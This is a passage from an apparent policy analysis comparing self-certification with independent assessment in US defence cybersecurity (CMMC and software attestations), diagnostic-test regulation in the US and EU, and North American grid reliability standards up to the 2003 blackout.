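Small firms have better grounds to complain about unnecessary work. CSIS found that large contractors were demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that did not handle controlled unclassified information, in case they might later. Newcomers also have to pay for security and an assessment before they can compete for their first contract, which favours established suppliers. These problems are reasons to narrow the requirement or subsidize compliance. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* notes that the draft annual defence bill already included a $50 million grant programme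 to help small firms pay for assessments.

It is harder to establish how many firms CMMC was driving out. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, observe that the defence industry has shrunk considerably over the past fifteen years, especially among small firms. CMMC entered contracts only in November 2025, so it cannot explain most of that decline, though some firms may have left in anticipation.

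### Was there a shortage of assessors?

According to McLaughlin and Rishikof, the Pentagon described a shortage of assessors, with roughly 100,000 companies needing assessment and about 100 assessors available. The figure of 100 appears to be a count of assessment companies rather than people. CSIS reports that 92 organizations were approved in late 2025, with a total of 633 certified assessors.

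McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that these assessors had too few customers. Using monthly figures from the Cyber AB, they calculate that assessors working at half their available capacity could have issued about 2,939 Level 2 certificates between November 2025 and June 2026. The assessors issued 1,666. New certificates rose from 123 to 279 a month over the period, while the number possible at half capacity passed 400.

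This shows only that assessors could handle the demand before Phase II, when few contracts required a certificate. Certificates last three years, so if 100,000 companies need one, assessors would have to issue about 2,800 a month, which is about seven times the half-capacity figure and more than three times full capacity. But the requirement would have spread gradually through new contracts until late 2028, and assessment companies might have hired quickly once customers had to come to them. The Pentagon was probably right about the eventual shortage, but the figures are weak evidence that Phase II could not have begun in November 2026 with a limited number of contracts.

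In 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not assessed and documented how it would deal with a lack of private assessors. Pentagon officials told GAO that they could grant waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not solve the underlying problem and that frequent use could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying security.

The suspension may make a future shortage of assessors worse. Assessment companies trained staff because the Pentagon had published a date when contractors would need audits. The suspension came four months before that date, so the companies have less reason to invest ahead of the next one. A lack of assessors has also delayed the European Union's rules for diagnostic tests.

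### What remained in force

Contractors still have to implement the 110 controls. The Department of War says it will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". A company at Level 2 assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year. Its status lapses if it misses an affirmation.

The Pentagon has removed the independent examiner but kept the new pass mark, so the requirements are still stricter than they were before CMMC. According to Summit 7, a company now needs at least 88 out of 110 points for conditional Level 2 status and has to close the remaining gaps within 180 days. Only certain controls can be left unmet for that long.

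Davies's broader criticism of the audits is that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records a company's condition on one day while threats change constantly (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She also objected that CMMC protected data but did nothing to make a production line resilient to attack. Both points are sound, but they also apply to a self-assessment every three years, which covers the same controls and is less reliable. Continuous monitoring might be better than either, and the Pentagon could have kept the audits while it developed a monitoring system.

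### A suspension by memo

CMMC is based on two binding regulations that the Pentagon adopted after public comment and has not repealed. McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that the Pentagon cannot suspend such rules by memorandum. They concede that it probably has discretion to delay a phase, since the rules already provide for a gradual introduction. But in their view, ordering officials to remove requirements from existing contracts goes further than a delay. So does forbidding all waivers during the review, because the rules require senior officials to decide on waivers case by case.

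On 3 September the Pentagon's head of contracting policy issued a class deviation, a formal instruction to depart from the normal purchasing rules. MeriTalk reports that contracting officers must remove the third-party requirements under it. This strengthened the suspension inside the Pentagon, but agencies do not normally seek public comment on class deviations either, so the objection still applies.

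Assessment companies that invested in the programme would be natural plaintiffs. A successful lawsuit could bring back outside checks, whereas in the food and spaceflight cases litigation and legal limits mostly hindered stronger federal oversight. McLaughlin and Rishikof caution that a court might grant relief only to the companies that sued. The Pentagon could also remove much of the legal problem by proposing a new rule in the ordinary way.

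### The task force's options

A task force had 60 days, until 11 September, to review the whole programme. Ramish and Prince quote the memorandum as asking the task force for a framework that "replaces prohibitive, third-party compliance models" with something more scalable and realistic.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Davies said over half supported the pause and some degree of reform, but people who dislike a programme have more reason to respond. When assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that its suppliers were following federal policy, she acknowledged that it still had to solve that problem. The Cyber AB, whose business depends on CMMC, described the programme's market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy" but supported cutting duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations. Some outside experts wanted limited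 changes to the assessments, while others wanted a broader shift towards measuring security outcomes, according to MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future*.

In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported the short- and medium-term steps the task force had outlined. As Hive Systems summarizes them, the simpler steps were more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information and clearer rules on which systems a company must protect. The Pentagon might later give credit for work done under other cybersecurity frameworks, change the deadlines for fixing gaps and adopt a newer revision of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form.

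At the end of October, the Pentagon had approved none of these options and had set no new date for outside assessments. CMMC remains in Phase I.

### Software and the attestation form

The government's rules for the software it buys grew out of the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020. Russian intelligence officers had broken into the systems SolarWinds used to build its network-management software and hidden malicious code in an update. Thousands of customers, including several federal agencies, installed the update. Checking the agencies' own networks would not have prevented this, because the update came from a trusted supplier.

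In May 2021 President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to identify good practices for developing software securely. In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed those practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common form for these attestations in March 2024, and agencies began collecting it that June, starting with the most critical software.

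On the form, a company declared that it:

- built its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and separate systems for development
- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy
- kept records of where its own code and outside components came from
- used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities, and had a way for outsiders to report them.

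The chief executive or someone with authority to bind the company had to sign the attestation. A company could instead supply an assessment by an approved third party. If it could not attest to a practice, it could describe the gap and its plan for closing it, and the agency could seek an extension from OMB.

The form covered how a company worked, and a company that followed every practice could still ship a program with a serious flaw. The form also gave the agency almost no evidence, only a signature unless the agency asked for more documents.

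### The plan to verify attestations

Biden tried to add verification in Executive Order 14144, which he signed on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. The order said that some suppliers had committed to good practices and then failed to fix well-known vulnerabilities in their products.

Under the plan, companies would have sent CISA machine-readable attestations, along with supporting evidence and a list of the agencies that used the software. CISA would have checked every attestation for completeness and tested a sample against the evidence. The government would have published the results by company and product, and the order encouraged officials to refer failed attestations to the Justice Department. Testing a sample would have cost much less than auditing every company, and would still have given companies a reason to make every attestation accurate, since they would not have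 known which ones CISA would select.

President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025, before they took effect. He kept instructions for NIST to update its guidance on secure development and to work with industry to show companies how to apply it. The attestation requirement itself stayed in force until OMB rescinded it on 23 January 2026.

OMB called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that a single approach did not suit every agency and that the policy ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now uses its own risk assessment to decide what assurance to demand, and continued use of the form is optional. Of the five endings, this is a repeal without a government-wide successor.

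"Unproven" was a fair description, because agencies had been collecting the forms for only nineteen months and nobody had shown that they made software safer. But the sampling programme that the administration had cancelled would have produced some of the missing evidence. The burden is also debatable. A company that sells the same product to twenty agencies could send them all one form, but if each agency makes its own decisions, the company may receive a separate questionnaire from each.

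Jake Williams, a researcher at the consultancy Hunter Strategy, warned after the June 2025 order that companies would be able to copy NIST's sample practices without following their spirit. He also said that very few organizations complied with the full NIST framework, because it imposed demanding requirements on development environments that were usually chaotic. If he is right, many of the signed attestations may have been inaccurate, although the form covered only part of the framework. Inaccurate attestations would support OMB's complaint that the exercise had become paperwork, but they would also have been a reason to check the forms.

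### The False Claims Act as a substitute for audits

The government can still use the False Claims Act to punish suppliers that lie about their security. Congress passed the law in 1863, after contractors had cheated the Union Army. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so an executive who signs a security score without asking how it was calculated could still be liable.

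The Act also lets an employee or other insider sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knows that a company has no two-factor authentication therefore has a financial reason to report that its score is false, and the government does not need to send an inspector to find out. The Justice Department has pursued such cases systematically since it launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021.

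Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* concludes from the MORSECORP case and an $875,000 settlement with the Georgia Tech Research Corporation that a company can be liable even if no data is stolen. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, and that a laboratory doing defence work ran without antivirus software. The corporation settled without admitting liability.

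Whether this is enough to deter contractors from lying depends on how often false statements are discovered. Suppose a dishonest firm saves $388,600, the SBA's estimate of the cost of complying without an outside assessment. If the firm expects to pay $4.6 million when caught, as MORSECORP did, lying is unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds about 8%. If it expects to pay $875,000, the chance has to exceed about 44%. This is only an illustration, because it omits legal fees and lost contracts, and settlements vary with the value of the work. But it suggests that the threat is weakest for small contractors, which have less government revenue at stake and fewer employees who might report them.

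The Act also punishes dishonesty rather than poor security. Before CMMC, a contractor could truthfully report a score of −142 without liability. Now that a Level 2 contractor needs 88 points to be eligible, a company with a low score has to improve, give up the work or lie. Accredited assessors would have made lying difficult. Ramish and Prince therefore expect the risk of False Claims Act liability to grow during the suspension, because contractors have to keep affirming a status that nobody else has checked.

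Penalties also come late. More than four years passed between MORSECORP's false score and its settlement, and in that time a foreign intelligence service could have copied all the valuable information on the company's systems. An audit before the contract might have kept that information off the systems until they were secure.

For software, the repeal of the attestation mandate also weakens the Act, because an agency that no longer asks for the form has one less signed statement to hold a company to. Suppliers can still be liable for other statements they make. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had misrepresented the security of software it sold to federal agencies. Illumina denied the allegations, which the government based on the company's other statements about meeting security standards.

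## Diagnostic tests: how the United States and Europe tried to end self-validation

To validate a medical test, someone runs it on samples whose true status is known and counts the wrong answers. In self-validation, the maker does this itself and starts selling the test without an outside check. Regulators have recently tried to end the practice for three groups of tests. In the United States, FDA let makers of COVID-19 antibody tests self-validate for seven weeks before reversing the policy. Its rule on tests that laboratories make for their own use lasted less than eleven months before a judge struck it down. The European Union decided in 2017 to require independent assessment of most tests, but a later extension gave makers of some older tests until the end of 2029 to comply.

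### The antibody-test policy of March 2020

An antibody test checks the blood for antibodies, which the body makes in response to an infection. It can show that someone has had a disease, but not whether they have it now. In early 2020 researchers mainly wanted such tests to estimate how far the coronavirus had spread. Nobody knew whether antibodies protected people from catching it again.

During a health emergency, FDA can let a company sell an unapproved test under an emergency use authorization. This takes less evidence than normal approval, but FDA still examines the data. On 16 March 2020, the agency waived this review for antibody tests. A developer could start selling once it had validated its test and notified FDA. Test reports had to state that FDA had not reviewed the test and that the test could not diagnose an infection. Shah and Shuren, in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy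 on Antibody Tests*, explain that FDA meant to limit the tests to laboratories with special expertise. Several of these laboratories ran their own checks on commercial kits before using them.

FDA had just seen how compulsory review could leave the country short of tests. On 4 February it had authorized a test for active infection from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and for more than three weeks no other developer had an authorization. Contamination during manufacturing made the CDC test unusable in many public laboratories. On 21 February FDA learned that only seven public laboratories were using it, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's watchdog. FDA Law Blog's *All Too Few (Two Year Version)* (2022) blames FDA for the shortage, arguing that it discouraged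 laboratories from developing their own tests by blocking them from offering any. The watchdog found that many laboratories had not known they could apply for authorization.

FDA also had few reviewers and chose to assign them to tests for active infection. It planned to revisit the antibody policy after authorizing several tests, so the policy was interim, but it had no end date.

Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told FDA they planned to sell antibody tests, and 164 had done so by the end of April, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws*. By 4 May the agency had authorized only 12 antibody tests. Some companies falsely claimed FDA approval, and others promoted their tests for home use or diagnosis, which the policy did not allow. MedTech Dive reports that FDA officials later partly blamed government figures who had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen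 the economy.

On the same day in March, FDA offered a similar shortcut to commercial makers of tests for active infection, who could start selling if they applied for authorization within 15 business days. Few started selling before FDA authorized their tests. The inspector general could not establish why, but one developer that used the shortcut said insurers would not pay for its test until FDA had authorized it. Authorization also gave companies some protection from lawsuits. If these were the main reasons, buyers and insurers can lead sellers to wait for review even when the law does not require it.

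### How a 95% accurate test can mislead

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without antibodies who test negative. Even a test with 95% specificity performs poorly when few people have had the disease.

Suppose that 10,000 people take a test and 500 of them, or 5%, have antibodies. If the test has 95% specificity, it wrongly reports 5% of the other 9,500 as positive, which is 475 people. If its sensitivity is 90%, it correctly identifies 450 of the 500. Only 450 of the 925 people who test positive, or 49%, have antibodies, so a nurse who took a positive result as proof of past infection would be wrong slightly more often than right.

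| Specificity | False positives | True positives | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 99% | 95 | 450 | 83% |

The table assumes a sensitivity of 90% and that 5% of people have antibodies. If 20% had antibodies, about 82% of the positive results from the test with 95% specificity would be correct. The same kit could therefore be tolerable in a badly hit city and nearly useless in a town that had seen few cases.

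Shah and Shuren suggest that some people may need two tests. If the 925 people in the example took a second test of equal accuracy, about 405 of the true positives and 24 of the false positives would test positive again, so about 94% of those who tested positive twice would have antibodies. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, but two kits that react to the same harmless virus would give the same people false positives.

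A survey can correct for such errors, because researchers do not need to know which individual results are wrong. In the example, 9.25% of people test positive. To estimate how many have antibodies, researchers subtract the false-positive rate of 5% and divide by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. This gives 4.25 divided by 0.85, or the true figure of 5%. But if the manufacturer had claimed a specificity of 99% and the researchers had believed it, the same calculation would give 9.3%, nearly twice as high. FDA had justified early access partly by the tests' value for research, which depended on accuracy claims that the agency had not checked.

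### Government testing and the reversal of 4 May

FDA soon had an alternative to relying on manufacturers' data. It and other federal agencies helped the National Cancer Institute (NCI) set up a laboratory programme to test antibody kits, including some already on sale. NCI ran each kit on 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without. This was the first time the federal government had tested such products itself to inform FDA's authorizations.

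By early 2021 FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests that NCI evaluated lacked adequate performance data. FDA sent NCI some of those tests because it needed more evidence about them, so that figure may overstate the problem in the market as a whole. The sample panel was also small. A kit that got all 80 negative samples right could still have a true specificity as low as about 95.5%, at 95% confidence, so the panel was better for detecting bad tests than for identifying excellent ones.

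On 4 May 2020, FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization, with their validation data, within 10 business days of notifying the agency. For tests already on the market, the deadline was 18 May, according to National Law Review's *FDA Updates Policy to Curb Unreliable COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. FDA would remove companies that missed the deadline from its public list of tests and might take further action, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Big Changes in FDA’s Serology/Antibody Testing Requirements*.

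The agency also recommended minimum accuracy levels for the first time, of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity overall. These levels were modest. As the example above shows, if a test only just met them, most of its positive results would be false in a population where 5% had antibodies. Many authorized tests were estimated to do better. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives estimated specificities of about 95% to 100% for the tests authorized by late November 2020, but the uncertainty around some of these estimates extended down to 88%.

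Companies could keep selling their tests while FDA reviewed them, so the new policy did not immediately restore a check before sale. Expert laboratories that developed their own antibody tests did not have to apply at all. But FDA now received the evidence and could remove weak products. It had taken 167 tests off its list by November 2020 and 225 by February 2021. By then it had also sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on alert lists that let officials stop their products at the border. Some of the removed tests may have been accurate, because some companies may simply have failed to apply.

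Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021 that the March policy was "flawed". They said they would not have allowed sales without authorization if they had known then what they learned later. They wrote that other factors may have driven the flood of bad products, but "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* reprints long extracts from the article.

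In May 2020 Shuren was still defending the original policy, writing that early tests had produced useful information. His later account is more convincing because it admits a mistake and rests on test results that did not exist in March. But it also supports a larger role for FDA, which both officials had an institutional interest in defending. The CDC failure remains a good argument against requiring authorization, which protects nobody if the only authorized test does not work.

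### Tests made inside one laboratory

When a company sells a test kit to hospitals across the country, FDA regulates the kit as a medical device. A hospital laboratory can also design its own test and run it on samples that doctors send in. The laboratory runs these laboratory-developed tests on site and sends out only the patients' results.

FDA gained broad powers over medical devices in 1976. It considered laboratory-developed tests to be medical devices but generally chose not to use its powers over them, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Under a separate 1988 law, federal officials and accrediting bodies inspect laboratories' staff, procedures and quality controls. A laboratory must show how accurately its test measures a substance, but it does not normally have to prove to FDA beforehand that the result helps doctors diagnose or treat patients.

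The arrangement is an example of drift. In the 1970s laboratory-developed tests were mostly simple procedures for local patients or rare diseases. Laboratories now use them for complicated genetic analyses, sometimes on samples from all over the country, and a cancer patient's treatment may depend on the result. In 2014 FDA published draft guidance on how it would start enforcing its rules, but shelved the plan two years later. A bill to create a new oversight system failed in Congress in 2022.

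The pandemic gave unusual evidence of how well laboratories validate their own tests. From 29 February 2020, qualified laboratories could begin testing for active infection if they validated the test first, notified FDA, and applied for authorization within 15 business days. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had notified FDA. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that FDA later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed diagnostic tests and found design or validation problems in 82. Patient samples were scarce and laboratories were working very fast, so such problems may well be less common in ordinary times. But the laboratories also knew that FDA would soon read their data, which should have encouraged care.

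In August 2020 the health department told FDA to stop requiring authorization for laboratory-developed tests unless FDA first made a formal rule. The department reversed that position in November 2021. A scholarly case study, *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, argued that the August decision would probably do little for the supply of antibody tests, since the bottlenecks had been in commercial tests. It also noted that even laboratories certified for the most complex work vary greatly in size and capacity.

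FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, a formal rule made in May 2024, ended the general policy of enforcement discretion and added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products. The agency planned to phase in the requirements over four years, starting with error reporting and ending with reviews of evidence before sale. To limit disruption, it intended to leave most existing tests out of those reviews, so most of the burden would have fallen on new tests.

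Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that FDA had exceeded its authority. He reasoned that a device under the statute is a physical product, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a service that trained professionals perform with such products. He also saw Congress's creation of a separate system for overseeing laboratories as evidence that it had not given the job to FDA. Because *Chevron* deference had ended, he did not have to accept FDA's reading of the statute.

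FDA did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 it removed the ten words. AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion services, had joined a healthcare coalition that objected to the rule. According to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), the coalition feared heavy costs for laboratories, less innovation and worse patient care. A hospital that treats a few dozen children with a rare disorder might drop a useful test if it had to pay for a full FDA application, and manufacturers might not offer a replacement.

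FDA's own estimates favoured the rule. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the notice that restored the old text, puts the benefits lost at about $3.7 billion a year and the costs saved at about $1.4 billion. The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion for lost benefits and from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion for savings. Because these ranges overlap, the rule could have cost more than it was worth, and the figures leave out any effect on innovation. The court decided whether the law allowed the rule, not whether the rule was a good idea. Laboratories went back to validating their own tests under the 1988 inspection system.

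### Europe's 1998 directive and its replacement

In the European Union, manufacturers could normally sell diagnostic tests on the basis of self-declaration. Under a directive adopted in 1998, a manufacturer prepared a technical file, declared that its test met the essential requirements and applied the CE mark. The main exceptions were tests that patients used themselves and tests on two lists, which included HIV tests, blood-group tests and blood glucose meters. Makers of these products needed a certificate from a notified body, an organization authorized by a national government to assess products. Most notified bodies are private companies, and manufacturers pay their fees.

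A fixed list goes out of date when a new disease appears. COVID-19 was not on either list, so a company in Europe could lawfully self-declare an antibody test for laboratory use throughout 2020. Self-declaration was the normal rule there, whereas FDA's March policy was a temporary exception to its authorization requirement.

In 2017 the EU replaced the directive with the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which sorts tests into four classes by risk. Class D contains the highest-risk tests, such as those that screen donated blood for serious infections. Many cancer and genetic tests are in class C, a cholesterol test is in class B, and class A covers products such as laboratory instruments and specimen containers. Only makers of class A products can still rely entirely on their own declaration, but they need a notified body if the product is sterile.

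The European Commission estimated in 2021 that notified bodies checked about 8% of diagnostic tests under the directive and would have to check about 80% under the regulation. Most of the manufacturers affected had never needed a certificate for those products. The law gave them five years to prepare, until 26 May 2022.

### Too few assessors

About twenty notified bodies had handled diagnostic tests under the directive, but they needed a new designation to work under the regulation. In October 2021, seven months before the deadline, only six had one, all in Germany, France or the Netherlands. By early 2024, twelve bodies were designated, still fewer than under the directive, and they had to assess roughly ten times the share of the market.

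One reason for the slow start was that lawmakers had made it harder to become a notified body, partly in response to a scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse. The French company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a notified body's certificate. Under the new rules, experts from the Commission and several countries help examine each applicant before its home country designates it. This was a sensible response to a failure of third-party assessment, but it delayed the designation of the assessors the new system needed.

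The pandemic made matters worse because travel restrictions interfered with factory audits, and companies and health authorities had more urgent work. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* lists insufficient preparation by companies, strict requirements and the limited capacity of notified bodies among the reasons for the extensions. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes them to the capacity bottleneck.

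The EU postponed the deadline twice for tests already on the market, in January 2022 and June 2024.

| Existing tests | Original deadline | Deadline set in 2022 | Deadline set in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with a notified-body certificate under the 1998 directive | May 2024 | May 2025 | December 2027 |
| Self-declared, class D | May 2022 | May 2025 | December 2027 |
| Self-declared, class C | May 2022 | May 2026 | December 2028 |
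| Self-declared, class B or sterile class A | May 2022 | May 2027 | December 2029 |

Parts of the regulation still applied during these extensions. From May 2022, a new test that needed a notified body's certificate had to get it before sale. Makers of older tests could use the extra time only if they did not significantly change the test's design or purpose. They also had to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents during the transition.

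The 2022 extension gave manufacturers more time without requiring them to start the certification process. Under the 2024 extension, a company had to set up a quality management system by May 2025 and apply to a notified body by May of 2025, 2026 or 2027, depending on the risk class. It then had four months to sign an agreement with the notified body. A manufacturer that missed these steps lost the later deadline. These conditions let legislators extend the stopgap without rewarding companies for waiting, although notified bodies still had to process the applications.

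The regulation treats hospital laboratories differently. They can make tests for their own patients without a notified body if they meet conditions that include documenting their methods and publishing a declaration. They will also have to justify using their own test when an equivalent commercial product exists, but lawmakers postponed that requirement to 2028 and then to the end of 2030. Europe kept a special route for laboratory-developed tests, but its legislation established that the product rules cover them. FDA had tried to establish this by regulation.

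### The simplification proposal of December 2025

Complaints continued despite the extra time. The European Parliament called for changes to the law in October 2024, and the Commission consulted industry and the public in 2025. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an official evaluation of the rules for diagnostics and other devices found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments intended to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025).

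Under the 2017 regulation, certificates last at most five years. The proposal would remove that limit and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews based on risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). It would also make the conditions for clinical evidence more flexible. Four days before the proposal, the Commission had published separate draft rules on how notified bodies should conduct assessments.

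Ending automatic renewals would free assessors to examine tests that have never had an outside check. But a manufacturer whose certificate is expiring has to show that its test still deserves one. Under periodic review, the notified body would instead have to find a reason to intervene, and it may hesitate to do so against a paying client. Much will depend on how frequent and thorough the reviews are. Notified bodies would keep their role, however, so the proposal would make outside assessment lighter without restoring the system of 1998.

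Negotiators have already rejected one change, the Commission's plan to exempt medical devices and diagnostics that use artificial intelligence from much of the EU's AI Act. On 7 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to keep these products fully within the Act's scope, Gleiss Lutz reports. Both institutions must also approve the simplification proposal itself. In March 2026 Simmons & Simmons expected adoption by that summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). That was optimistic, since the 2017 regulation took more than four years from proposal to adoption.

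### Legal power and the capacity to check

FDA could easily reverse the antibody policy because its authority over commercial kits was not in serious doubt. The March policy was only a promise not to enforce an existing requirement, and FDA could withdraw it by publishing another document. Manufacturers had relied on that promise for seven weeks at most. Independent test results also arrived while the market was new and doctors did not yet depend on the products, so removing a bad antibody test seldom left a patient without necessary care.

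Enforcement discretion for laboratory-developed tests was also a promise not to enforce, but it was harder to withdraw because laboratories had relied on it for nearly half a century and had strong reasons to defend it in court. FDA had seldom used the power it claimed, so no court had settled whether that power existed. Waiting also lost FDA a legal argument. If it had made a formal rule in the years after its 2014 draft guidance, it could have asked a judge for *Chevron* deference, which was no longer available by 2025. It might still have lost, since Judge Jordan thought the statute clearly excluded these tests.

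Europe's legislators did not have this problem, because they could rewrite the law, but they lacked enough people to carry it out. The original deadline would have been hard to enforce, because hospitals would have lost access to thousands of tests that they used every day, most of which probably worked. That made an extension hard to oppose. The Pentagon also cited a shortage of assessors when it suspended its cybersecurity audits in July 2026, but it set no new date. The EU, by contrast, kept dates in its law and continued to require certificates for new products.

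Some of the European delay was avoidable. The 2017 law gave nearly all self-declared tests the same deadline, whether they screened donated blood or measured cholesterol. Legislators did not stagger the dates by risk until 2022, when they were already short of time. Starting with class D would have directed the few available assessors to the highest-risk tests and given other assessors several years to build capacity. The law could also have linked each deadline to the number of notified bodies in operation, but it would then have needed a separate deadline for manufacturers to apply, because otherwise they could have gained by waiting.

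FDA had a much smaller task in 2020. NCI could run a kit on 110 samples and report how often it was wrong, whereas a European notified body has to audit a company and examine its technical and clinical evidence. Even so, Shuren and Stenzel thought the testing programme had started too late. They recommended that, before the next outbreak, the government set up the capacity to evaluate tests, so that manufacturers would not have to find their own patient samples and FDA would not have to choose between unchecked tests and a long wait.

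## The North American power grid: from voluntary to mandatory standards

For almost forty years, electric utilities in the United States followed reliability rules that they wrote themselves and that hardly anyone could enforce. The rules became binding on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and remain so. This is a much clearer case of replacement than the Pentagon's suspended audits or Europe's postponed test certificates.

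The utilities at first expected the voluntary rules to last. The rules became an interim regime in the 1990s, when the industry's own standards body decided that they needed legal force and began preparing for a law that Congress took years to pass.

### A council without powers

On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Utilities had linked their grids to share power, so a failure in one could spread to its neighbours. A 1967 bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the utilities, but it did not pass. In June 1968 the utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), with nine regional organizations under it. NERC's *Milestones* credits the 1967 bill with prompting the industry to act.

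The central rule was that the grid must always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. Suppose two lines each carry 60 megawatts into a town and neither can safely carry more than 100. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 and may fail too. The operator therefore has to prepare, for example by running a generator in the town so that the lines carry less. After a failure, operators had 30 minutes to make the system able to survive the next one.

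Compliance depended mainly on peer pressure. Utilities were mostly local monopolies that could recover the cost of reliability from their customers, and a careless company put neighbouring utilities at risk, which gave them good reason to complain. Regional councils reviewed their members' performance but could not fine them. After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but the government never did.

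### The industry asks for enforceable rules

Competition weakened these incentives in the 1990s. Independent generators and power traders entered the market, and a company that spent money on reliability could now lose business to one that did not. In 1992 NERC's board declared for the first time that compliance should be mandatory. After two major western blackouts in 1996, some companies in that region agreed by contract to pay fines if they broke certain rules.

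In 1997 a panel appointed by NERC and a task force of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board both concluded that Congress had to make the rules enforceable. The task force's paper, *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1998), called the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable". It recommended copying the securities industry, where private bodies write and enforce rules under a federal agency's supervision.

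The task force thought such a body would have more technical expertise than a government agency, cost taxpayers less, and get better compliance because companies would have helped write the rules. It also warned that the body might put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. To prevent this, it wanted a federal regulator to confirm each standard or return it with comments, and it wanted no single part of the industry to control the body.

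NERC meanwhile set up a trial compliance programme. Companies certified their own compliance, and NERC simulated the sanctions it would have imposed for violations. Its president, Michehl Gent, said the trial would allow the programme to start quickly once Congress acted, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability compliance up in 2000, NERC says*. The trial showed that NERC could not rely on self-certification without timely spot checks and audits. NERC also found it hard to judge whether its sanctions were large enough to change behaviour, since nobody had to pay them.

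In 2002 NERC recorded more than 500 violations, which would have led to over $9 million in fines, according to the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats. Had they been imposed, the fines would have averaged about $18,000 per violation, a small sum for a large utility.

### Stalled bills

Some opponents called mandatory standards unnecessary, but the larger obstacle was that Congress tied them to more divisive proposals. In the 1999–2000 Congress, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on reliability alone, while members of the responsible House committee held out for a comprehensive electricity bill. Later versions were part of even broader energy legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Regulatory Reform* (2005) describes a dispute over one of the accompanying proposals, which would have ended utilities' duty to buy power from certain independent generators.

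A 2002 energy bill failed because the House and Senate could not reconcile their versions. By the following summer, each chamber had passed a new bill. On 12 August, two days before the blackout, the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that both bills would create an electric reliability organization.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

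The trouble began in Ohio on a summer afternoon. At 12:15 a monitoring program at MISO, the organization that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, began giving bad results. An analyst corrected the data but forgot to switch the program back to automatic before going to lunch. At 13:31 a generator near Cleveland shut down. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility serving northern Ohio, stopped working. The server running it failed at 14:41 and the backup server at 14:54. For over an hour, nobody in the control room realized that the alarms were not working.

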